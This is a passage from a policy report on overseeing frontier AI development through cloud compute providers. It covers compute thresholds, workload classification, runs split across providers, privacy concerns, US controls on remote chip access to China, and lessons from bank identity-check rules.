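For the largest customers, total compute use is nearly useless as a measure for oversight. At the earlier estimate of $165 million for 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's $9.9 billion of spending in the third quarter of 2026 would buy about 60 times the threshold, so its total use would pass 10^26 FLOP roughly every day and a half, whatever the chips were doing. An authority can learn a good deal from compute accounting about an unknown company with 10,000 chips, but to learn anything about Anthropic from its providers, it needs to know which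 chips are training a model.

### Warnings before the threshold

Egan and Heim propose that each provider keep a running total for every customer, with warnings at set fractions of the threshold, such as 50% and 80%. The provider should direct customers approaching the threshold to the identity check, and should end a customer's access if the customer reaches the threshold without completing it.

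In the example above, a provider that assumed 50% utilization would get its first warning on day 52 and its second on day 83, and would count the customer as crossing the threshold on day 103. If the true utilization was 30%, the customer would finish on day 120 without reaching 80% of the threshold. The provider would have demanded an identity check that the rule did not require, which is a minor mistake. Assuming 30% when the truth was 50% would be worse, because the provider would miss a reportable run.

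Scarcity and lock-in make the threat to end access serious for a developer with an unfinished model and no other 10,000 chips to move it to. But the developer can work out the dates as easily as the provider can, so a check that starts only on day 103 gives it more than three months to make other arrangements. It makes more sense to check when the customer signs the contract, as Egan and Heim suggest for orders that specify the total in advance.

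They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use far less than the threshold or far more. The running total also needs a time limit, because a company that used the same 10,000 chips to answer users' questions, at 20% utilization, would pass 10^26 FLOP in under nine months without training anything.

### Telling training from other work

A large pretraining run, the long first stage of training, has a recognizable pattern. Thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange a lot of data with one another, and send little to the outside world. Chips used to answer users' questions tend to be busier by day than by night, and they communicate with the internet constantly. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers build automatic classifiers from these measurements, ask large customers to declare what they are running, and follow up when the classification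 is uncertain or doesn't match the declaration.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but comes from easy conditions. Classifiers trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware setups, so data from commercial clouds would be messier. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

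Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 sizable jobs, of which ten are reportable training runs, and its classifier misses 5% of reportable runs and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs. It will probably catch nine or ten of the reportable runs, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. If the provider first sets aside every job too small to matter and has 30 left, including the ten reportable runs, it can expect one false alarm, which it may be able to resolve with a phone call.

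*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Ansari considers workload classification ready for use with cooperative customers, but found no systematic test of how well it works when customers disguise their workloads. There is even less evidence on detecting training from power use, and according to Ansari, no published study gives a false-positive rate for it. A steady 20-megawatt load could be a training run, but the largest scientific supercomputers draw that much too, and power data alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

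Disguising a run usually makes the chips work less efficiently. If it wasted 20% of a $165 million run, the developer would lose $33 million. In the earlier illustration, an ordinary developer valued three years without oversight at $18 million, so it wouldn't disguise the run, but one that valued secrecy at $50 million a year might. Classifiers are therefore likely to work well on the developers who mind oversight least, as lock-in does.

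Reinforcement learning makes workloads harder to classify, even when nobody is hiding anything. In this later stage of training, the model generates enormous numbers of attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from the graded results. A cluster doing this may look partly like a training run and partly like a service for users. Heim and colleagues reached a favorable judgment about classifying large-scale pretraining and inference, but they published it before reinforcement learning took up a large share of frontier developers' compute.

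A provider can't see a customer's training data, what kind of model the customer built, or whether the customer ran a required safety test. The 2023 US order set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but a provider could not have checked which threshold applied. A provider also can't block one dangerous model without affecting the customer's other work, although it can easily close the whole account.

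| What the authority wants to know | Heim and colleagues in 2024 | Ansari in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Likely feasible with a rigorous process | Simple for one provider, hard to coordinate across several |
| How much compute it used | Feasible | Billing data usable now, but only within one provider |
| Whether it was training | Likely feasible for the largest jobs | Usable with cooperative customers, untested against evasion |
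| What data or tests it used | Not possible without seeing code or data | Needs further research and development |

Meters built into the chips could eventually provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers those counters weak evidence against a dishonest customer, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and did not make them tamper-resistant. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years.

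Developers could label their own workloads in the meantime. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could keep the error in these records to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the compute a company uses, the error at a company of Anthropic's size would still be large enough to hide more than three runs of 10^26 FLOP every quarter.

### Runs spread over several providers

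Compute structuring is named after structuring in banking, where customers split up transactions to stay under a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues think it is relatively straightforward to detect when a developer splits its work among one provider's data centers, because the provider can see all of its own machines. If the developer uses several accounts, the provider still has to connect them, which is one reason to trace beneficial owners.

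Reporting rules are harder to evade when there are fewer cloud providers, because a developer has fewer places to split its work. If every provider must report customers that use more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer with three providers to choose from can use at most 3 × 10^26 FLOP without being reported. With 30 providers, the limit is in theory ten times higher, but few providers have that much capacity to spare, and moving a model among 30 of them would be slow and conspicuous.

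Heim and colleagues used this point to argue that a well-placed threshold would deter structuring. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten suitable providers to stay below it. This argument was reasonable in 2024. But a model that takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP is below the US threshold even with a single provider, and a developer could keep one that takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP below it by using two.

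Lock-in does little to stop a developer from splitting its work among providers to evade oversight, because a developer tied to one cloud can still use others. The largest developers already use several clouds, so someone has to combine the providers' records even when no developer is trying to evade oversight.

The simplest reporting system would have each provider send an authority the verified identity and monthly chip-hours of every customer whose use exceeds a level well below the threshold. If that level were 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to split a 10^26 FLOP run across more than ten customer accounts to hide it. But 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, so the authority would also receive reports on many customers that never come near the threshold.

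Providers could exchange records directly, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this. They note that US antitrust authorities have said well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

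The records of computing speed that Heim and colleagues want would help expose a run split over time. If the customer in the example used 10,000 chips at 50% utilization but moved the work to a new provider every 40 days, each provider would count only 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Each would also see a rate of 1.1 × 10^19 operations per second, however, and could report the customer because that rate is enough to reach the threshold in 103 days. These records would help less if a developer divided a run among many sites at once, since each site would then have a low rate and a low total.

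### What a training threshold misses

These measurements are of little use if the models that matter fall below the reporting threshold. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26, many by a considerable margin. Under a 10^26 rule, even providers with perfect records would have had no runs to report for those models. As backslashN points out, some plans for international agreements assume that clusters too small to monitor are also too small to be dangerous, and Kaplan's disclosure makes that harder to believe.

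One cause is algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A 90-day run on H100s at 34% utilization would need about 38,000 chips today, 6,400 in a year and 1,100 in two. After roughly 15 months, the run would fall below even the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

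The most capable models may still exceed a fixed threshold, because their developers can combine better algorithms with more compute. The threshold is more likely to miss developers who reach similar capabilities a year or two later, perhaps with fewer precautions.

Later training stages also weaken the link between the size of the first stage and what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. California's law includes the later stages in its compute count, but a provider that hosts only one stage can't count the others. If a customer starts from a model someone else trained, the provider sees only the compute the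 customer adds.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use pretraining loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their own progress. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Only the developer can measure loss, and a cloud provider without access to the model cannot check the figure. A rule based on loss would therefore lack the independent verification that made providers attractive.

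Inference can substitute for training too. A model can try a problem many times and pick the best answer, or reason at greater length before replying. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which such a technique let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, but adds that the substitution works only within limits. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses enough compute for inference. A threshold that counts only training compute would miss such a model.

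Providers can still measure heavy inference, because they bill for it like any other use. But separate questions can run on separate machines that never communicate, so a customer can divide inference among providers far more easily than a training run. This also makes it easy to switch providers, since the customer only has to copy the finished model to another cloud and send some of its questions there.

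Thresholds are still defensible as a first filter, which is how *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them. They pick out models that deserve a closer look through notification, testing and risk assessment. The paper also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. An imprecise filter can still do this job if it doesn't miss too many of these models.

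Lowering the threshold would catch more of the efficient models but also bring in many more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. These numbers may be too high, since Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. There may therefore be no single threshold that keeps the list short and still includes every model of concern.

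A lower threshold also reduces the benefit of concentration. At 10^25 FLOP, the authority would have to supervise every company that can supply about 1,700 B200s, enough for a 90-day run of that size at 34% utilization.

It may be better to base the reporting duty on the customer's size. Providers could report any customer that spends more than a certain amount on AI chips in a year, whether for training or inference, and the authority could then ask the customer what it is doing. Providers can measure spending almost perfectly, and better algorithms reduce it only if the customer chooses to use less computing power. This rule would still miss a small developer with an unusually efficient method.

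### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reasons to object to closer monitoring. A competing cloud company can learn from a record of chip use when a developer began a large run and how big it was. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the more detailed measurements of how chips behave could also expose details of the customer's data. Egan and Heim expect a strong backlash from industry if the rules significantly affect privacy, citing Apple's 2016 fight with the FBI.

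The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of company executives that advises the US president, criticized a plan to make American providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee argued that the checks would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy problems, and make American providers less competitive. The last objection amounts to a prediction that foreign customers who dislike the checks will choose foreign providers instead.

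Those customers may also worry about where the records end up. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. For allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider report to the customer's home government, which could then share some of the information.

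Their main reply is that a scheme for frontier AI can be much narrower than the one the committee criticized, because it needs little beyond billing data and leaves almost all customers alone. Providers could also contact the authority only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is a good answer as long as the threshold is high. It gets weaker each time a regulator lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, or collects reports from below the threshold to help expose structuring, because both bring in more customers.

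Monitoring inference would be even more intrusive. A training run involves one company and its engineers, but as Ansari points out in *Beyond Training*, monitoring individual queries directly affects the privacy of the model's users. Reporting only a monthly total of inference chip-hours would avoid most of that problem, but it would not show what those users were doing.

Confidential computing might let an authority learn more about a customer's work while revealing less of it to the provider. A protected area of the chip runs the customer's program, keeps the code and data hidden even from the machine's owner, and issues a signed statement about what it ran. A developer could then prove, for example, that it had run a safety test, without handing over the model. Heim and colleagues consider this promising but unproven for regulation. Ansari, citing an older source, reports that the technology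 did not yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier training run requires. Nvidia has since advertised protection for data moving between its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

The same technology can also make monitoring harder, because a provider that can't see inside a suspicious workload needs the customer's help to investigate it. The provider would still know from its billing records how many chips the customer rented and for how long. A rule could therefore let large customers keep their work hidden only if they produce the signed statements the authority asks for, and let the provider suspend those that refuse.

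## What happened when the United States tried to control rented compute

The United States has been trying for nearly three years to control who can rent advanced AI chips, and its record is the closest thing to a real-world test of compute-based oversight. However, the rules concern Chinese and other foreign companies that the government wants to keep from using American chips, whereas a safety regulator would want domestic developers to stay with supervised providers and report what they do there. A company that could lose access to chips altogether has far more reason to look for another supplier than one that only has to report its work. The record therefore probably overstates how many developers would leave to avoid a reporting duty.

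### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The idea came from an order that President Trump had signed three years earlier to stop hackers abroad from renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers.

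Under the proposal, a provider would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment method, email address, phone number and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity, and make its foreign resellers do the same. If a provider learned that a foreign customer might be training a large model useful for cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to tell the department. The department could also order providers to restrict or refuse customers from a particular country.

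Industry groups objected that the definition of cloud services would include firms with nothing to do with AI, such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. They also worried, as did the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, that identity checks would make American providers less competitive. This worry had some basis, because the proposal covered only American companies and their resellers. A Malaysian or Japanese company with the same Nvidia chips would not have had to ask who its customers were.

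The department never issued a final rule, so nobody knows how many customers would have left. Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the legal basis for the training-run reports. The 2021 order remained in force, but American cloud companies still have no general duty to verify their foreign customers, and Microsoft is still asking for one.

### Chinese developers rent abroad

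Chinese developers were meanwhile renting chips that they could not buy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive technology, had decided this in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

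In May 2026, the bureau confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license to receive advanced chips wherever they operate (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy 1,000 of these chips, but it could rent the same number from a Singaporean company without one.

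Some of these rentals were very large. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese technology company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Parekh cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies.

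The largest known supplier was Megaspeed, a company nominally based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas rental alone could supply about a third of that compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

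Most suppliers in these reports were neoclouds or other small specialists, and American hyperscalers appear less often. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Reuters reported in 2024 that several Chinese entities had named Amazon's cloud in their tender documents and bought access through Chinese intermediaries. A hyperscaler that sells through a reseller may not know who is using the chips, which is why the 2024 proposal covered resellers.

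Chinese companies could also have rented legally from data centers inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. No reporting rule was in force, so if Tan is right, they were avoiding scrutiny they expected. The evidence is thin, because much less is known about what they rent in the United States than elsewhere. Price, spare capacity and distance to China may also have mattered.

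Lock-in did little to prevent these moves. Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds in China, with their own software and staff, but they could keep using those clouds while placing new work abroad. OpenAI similarly kept using Microsoft's cloud when it added other suppliers.

Lock-in then began to hinder American oversight, because it keeps customers with whichever provider they are using when a rule takes effect. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute under contracts of five to seven years. If the United States had introduced a reporting rule for American clouds in 2026, many of these customers would already have been committed until 2031 or later to providers the rule didn't cover.

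### Identity checks as a condition of sale

In January 2026, the United States attached identity checks to some chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced its presumption against licensing exports to China with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. To qualify, an exporter must show that the Chinese buyer will screen its remote users and keep unauthorized ones out. The exporter must also list remote users located in, or with a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

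This arrangement lets the bureau influence providers it could not otherwise regulate. A cloud company in Shanghai has no reason to obey an American identity rule unless it wants American chips. But the bureau has to judge from abroad whether the company checks its users, and the list could include most of the company's customers. The screening is also meant to exclude banned users, such as companies on US blacklists, and does not require anyone to report a training run.

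The rule has produced little evidence because few chips have shipped under it. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales in December 2025, less than a third as many chips as Megaspeed bought. Tan describes Beijing's response to the offer as lukewarm, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

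### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 finally covered overseas rental of compute. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

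The license requirement applies to the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips.

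Morrison Foerster explains several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid:

- A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so renting through a Singaporean branch does not help.
- Data centers count as one if their networks let them share resources and balance work as a unified whole.
- The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for Japanese customers may need a license before it offers them to a Chinese one, even if it was not involved in the original export.
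- Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not take them outside the rule.

The threshold also seems to apply to the total for all such customers. Twenty Chinese start-ups renting 50 B200s each would together use 36,000,000 TPP, three times the limit, although none would cross it alone.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. According to the text, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". An operator that expects to earn $120 million from the rest of a Chinese contract will give it up for this reason only if access to future chips is worth more than the $120 million plus whatever it would owe the customer for ending the contract early. Most operators need new chips to stay in business, but one that plans to close when its present chips wear out would lose little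 from such restrictions. Operators may face other legal risks, since Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau makes significant but contestable assertions about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers.

A separate provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian neocloud has to apply for one. American hyperscalers are investing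 more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, by Tan's count, and the exemption may give them a larger share of those markets. If it does, regulators would have fewer firms to supervise, and most of those firms would be subject to American law.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. ByteDance and Alibaba both use such systems heavily, and the same chips can train a language model. Heim and colleagues found that a provider can't tell what kind of model a customer is training without seeing the customer's code or data. The provider may therefore have to rely on the customer's description.

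### What the threshold amounts to

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The B200 can perform 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. An operator can provide Chinese companies with 758 H200s or 333 B200s before it crosses the threshold. B200s usually come in servers of eight, so 42 servers would exceed it.

Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the combined speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750,000 trillion operations per second. If the chips run for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, as in the earlier examples, they deliver:

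7.5 × 10^17 operations per second × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table uses 16-bit arithmetic and treats INF Tech's chips as B200s. With 8-bit arithmetic and the same utilization, the total would be about 4 × 10^24.

| Cluster or rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 758 H200s or 333 B200s | 12 million | 1 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
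| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 6.9 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 8.9 × 10^25 |

A cluster at the threshold would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule applies to much smaller customers than the American reporting thresholds do. That seems sensible given how much developers now achieve with less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Running the chips that INF Tech rented for 90 days would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although Tan plays down the rental as orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model.

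The low threshold also brings many more firms under supervision. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H200s rent for about $13 million a year, and many data centers can supply that many chips. Each must find out who owns and controls its customers. Tan cites assessments by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that work on hardware shipments already stretches the bureau.

An operator doesn't have to estimate utilization, because TPP depends only on the hardware. Splitting a rental is also harder than it would be under a 10^26 FLOP rule. To stay below the threshold everywhere, Tencent would have to divide its 15,000 B200s among at least 46 data centers, none of them linked and none with other Chinese customers. If it connected them for a single training run, the bureau might well decide that they were linked. But 46 separate operators would each see only a modest customer,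 and the rule doesn't obviously give any of them a way to learn about the others.

### The first weeks

The rule had large effects before any license deadline arrived. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. The firm estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or canceled (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

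Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced compute to work with, no matter when they had started leasing abroad, and that this would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers overseas. Long contracts evidently did not protect these customers, because a contract is of limited use if the operator has to drop the customer to keep its own supply.

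Two weeks of reports are not enough to show how well the rule works. Nvidia is also under close scrutiny in Congress, and might have moved more slowly without it. A halt on shipments to whole countries also affects customers with no Chinese tenants, so some of the lost business may return once licenses arrive.

It's also too early to know where Chinese developers will go. SemiAnalysis thinks they may train at home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would make sense, because inference is easier to divide among small sites than training is. Others may turn to smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. Part of their public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers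 from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. They acknowledge that this gap includes ordinary servers, so it does not measure smuggling directly.

They might also use data centers in the United States. The November rule concerns overseas data centers, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers on American soil and use them from abroad. Tan had warned in May that a rule limited to foreign data centers would encourage this. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would close both routes by letting the bureau regulate remote access itself as an export.

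Closing both routes has a downside for oversight. Tan argues that renting to Chinese developers may let American intelligence agencies see what those developers can do, because US surveillance law applies to the cloud companies that host them. A ban would end that visibility. If Chinese developers did move to American clouds, where they would be easier to watch, they would do so because compute was scarce. As new customers, they would have no switching costs to keep them there.

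### Nvidia as a point of control

Nvidia, the chip supplier, responded most quickly to the November rule and was reportedly already demanding customer lists from neoclouds. A government could build on this by requiring Nvidia to collect verified identities, or by receiving the lists itself.

The case for doing so rests on concentration and lock-in one step up the supply chain. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so an agency would have very few firms to supervise. Neoclouds also find it hard to leave Nvidia, because their customers' software runs on its CUDA platform and few other suppliers can sell them chips in quantity. A developer can escape a strict cloud company by renting from a lenient one, but if both need Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can impose the same condition on each. Tan warns that strict American conditions could eventually push foreign data centers toward Chinese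 chips. At present, Chinese suppliers have very few chips to export.

The Megaspeed case is the main evidence against relying on Nvidia. Nvidia made the company an official cloud partner and sold it chips for years. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. It later said it had identified substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

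A chip maker can count what it ships, but after delivery it has to visit a building to learn where the chips are, and it can't see what they are doing. It knows even less once the chips are resold. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that an online liquor retailer's subsidiary sold a set of banned Nvidia servers in China to a drone distributor, which now rents them to the developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, Moonshot would not have appeared on any customer list Nvidia could have asked for. The operators now trying to sell their chips may pass them to more owners Nvidia has never dealt with.

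The other difficulty is that Nvidia earns money from each sale, so it has the same conflict of interest as a cloud provider. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. Customer lists would also be commercially valuable to Nvidia, because they would show which developers are growing and which neoclouds depend on a single tenant. If the government relies on such lists, it should probably require them by law and limit what Nvidia can do with them.

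Even a diligent chip supplier could replace only part of what a cloud provider does for oversight. The supplier can help an agency find providers and check how many chips they have, which would be valuable for overseeing neoclouds that appear within months. But the agency would still need the providers to report who is currently renting the chips and for how long. Nvidia's lists also would not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, on which Anthropic trains many of its models.

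### Microsoft's proposal

In December 2026, Brad Smith of Microsoft was due to call again for cloud companies to screen their AI customers, The News International reported. Smith has argued for something like this since 2023, when Microsoft published a plan for AI regulation that compared the duty to banks' duty to screen theirs.

The security case for identity checks is stronger now than it was then. A Malaysian operator needs a license to supply 15,000 B200s to a Chinese developer, but an American cloud company can still rent the developer the same chips in Texas, unless other sanctions apply. Identity checks would still allow such rentals, but they would give investigators the customer's verified name and owner, and make it harder for a blacklisted company to rent through a shell. Unlike the federal rules so far, Smith's proposal is about customers who develop AI, wherever they come from.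 If it covers American developers, it would be the closest of these measures to domestic safety oversight.

Microsoft would also have commercial reasons to favor screening. It already has to know its large customers well enough to judge whether they can pay, so the extra work would be modest. A compliance office would cost a small neocloud far more per chip, so a screening rule could raise the costs of Microsoft's smaller rivals more than its own. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government the power to forbid sales, which is much more damaging to a cloud business than screening. A company that expected one or the other would prefer screening.

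As reported, the proposal covers only major US cloud providers, which makes the first of these motives less likely, since small competitors would escape the cost. However, the overseas record suggests that customers who dislike scrutiny go to small specialists and resellers, and the proposal would leave American neoclouds available to them. The November rule is a better model because it applies to any data center that provides enough compute, whatever the size of its operator.

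A domestic version could count chips in the same way, with a higher threshold if the aim is to exempt ordinary businesses. A threshold of 120,000,000 TPP, ten times the November one, would cover customers with more than 3,333 B200s, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Chinese developers who lost their chips in Johor and rented that many in Texas would then appear in a report to the government, whereas at present only the cloud company would know.

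## What bank identity checks show about rules enforced through intermediaries

Proposals to make cloud companies check their customers copy a duty that banks have had for decades. Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on banking because its rules are mature, and shortly before President Biden's 2023 order, the newsletter Interconnected wrote that such a rule would in effect turn clouds into banks. The American controls on rented chips are too recent to show much about long-run compliance, but researchers have studied the banking rules for much longer, partly through experiments in which banks and other firms did not know researchers were observing them.

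### What banks must do

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards, and about 180 countries now accept them. A bank must establish who each customer is and, if the customer is a company, which people ultimately own or control it. It must also watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government. Other businesses that criminals might use, including firms that set up companies for a fee, must also identify their customers.

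In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes many of these rules. According to *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026), FinCEN counts 14,554 institutions, including 8,988 banks, that must identify the owners of their corporate customers. By FinCEN's rough estimate, these institutions open about 5.5 million accounts for companies and other legal entities each year.

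American banks cannot legally tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report on it. Regulators clarified in September 2026 that banks may still discuss the underlying facts, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains. Similar secrecy would help a cloud provider that fears losing a customer, because the customer can't leave over a report it doesn't know about. It would help less with training-run reporting, since a developer that crosses a published compute threshold can assume that its provider has reported the run.

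### Shopping for an anonymous company

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that form companies follow the identity rule. These firms often sell shell companies, which do no business but can hold a bank account, sign a contract or rent AI chips. If nobody has recorded who owns a shell company, a cloud provider may not learn who its customer is, even if it checks the company's papers carefully.

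*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes both rounds of the experiment. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company in order to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. They emailed firms around the world to ask what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. They randomly varied the consultant's nationality and other signs of risk. A firm complied fully if it required a certified copy of a photo ID, and partially if it accepted an uncertified copy.

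In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers sent 7,146 requests to almost 3,800 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. They received no answer to 4,365 requests and a refusal to 747. In 1,418 cases the firm asked for photo ID, and in 616 cases, or 22% of the replies, it offered a company without asking for any. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 11 firms to find one that asked for no identification.

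Most American firms ignored the emails, but 274 of the 660 that answered were willing to form an anonymous company. International standards prohibited this, though American law generally did not yet require such firms to identify a company's owners.

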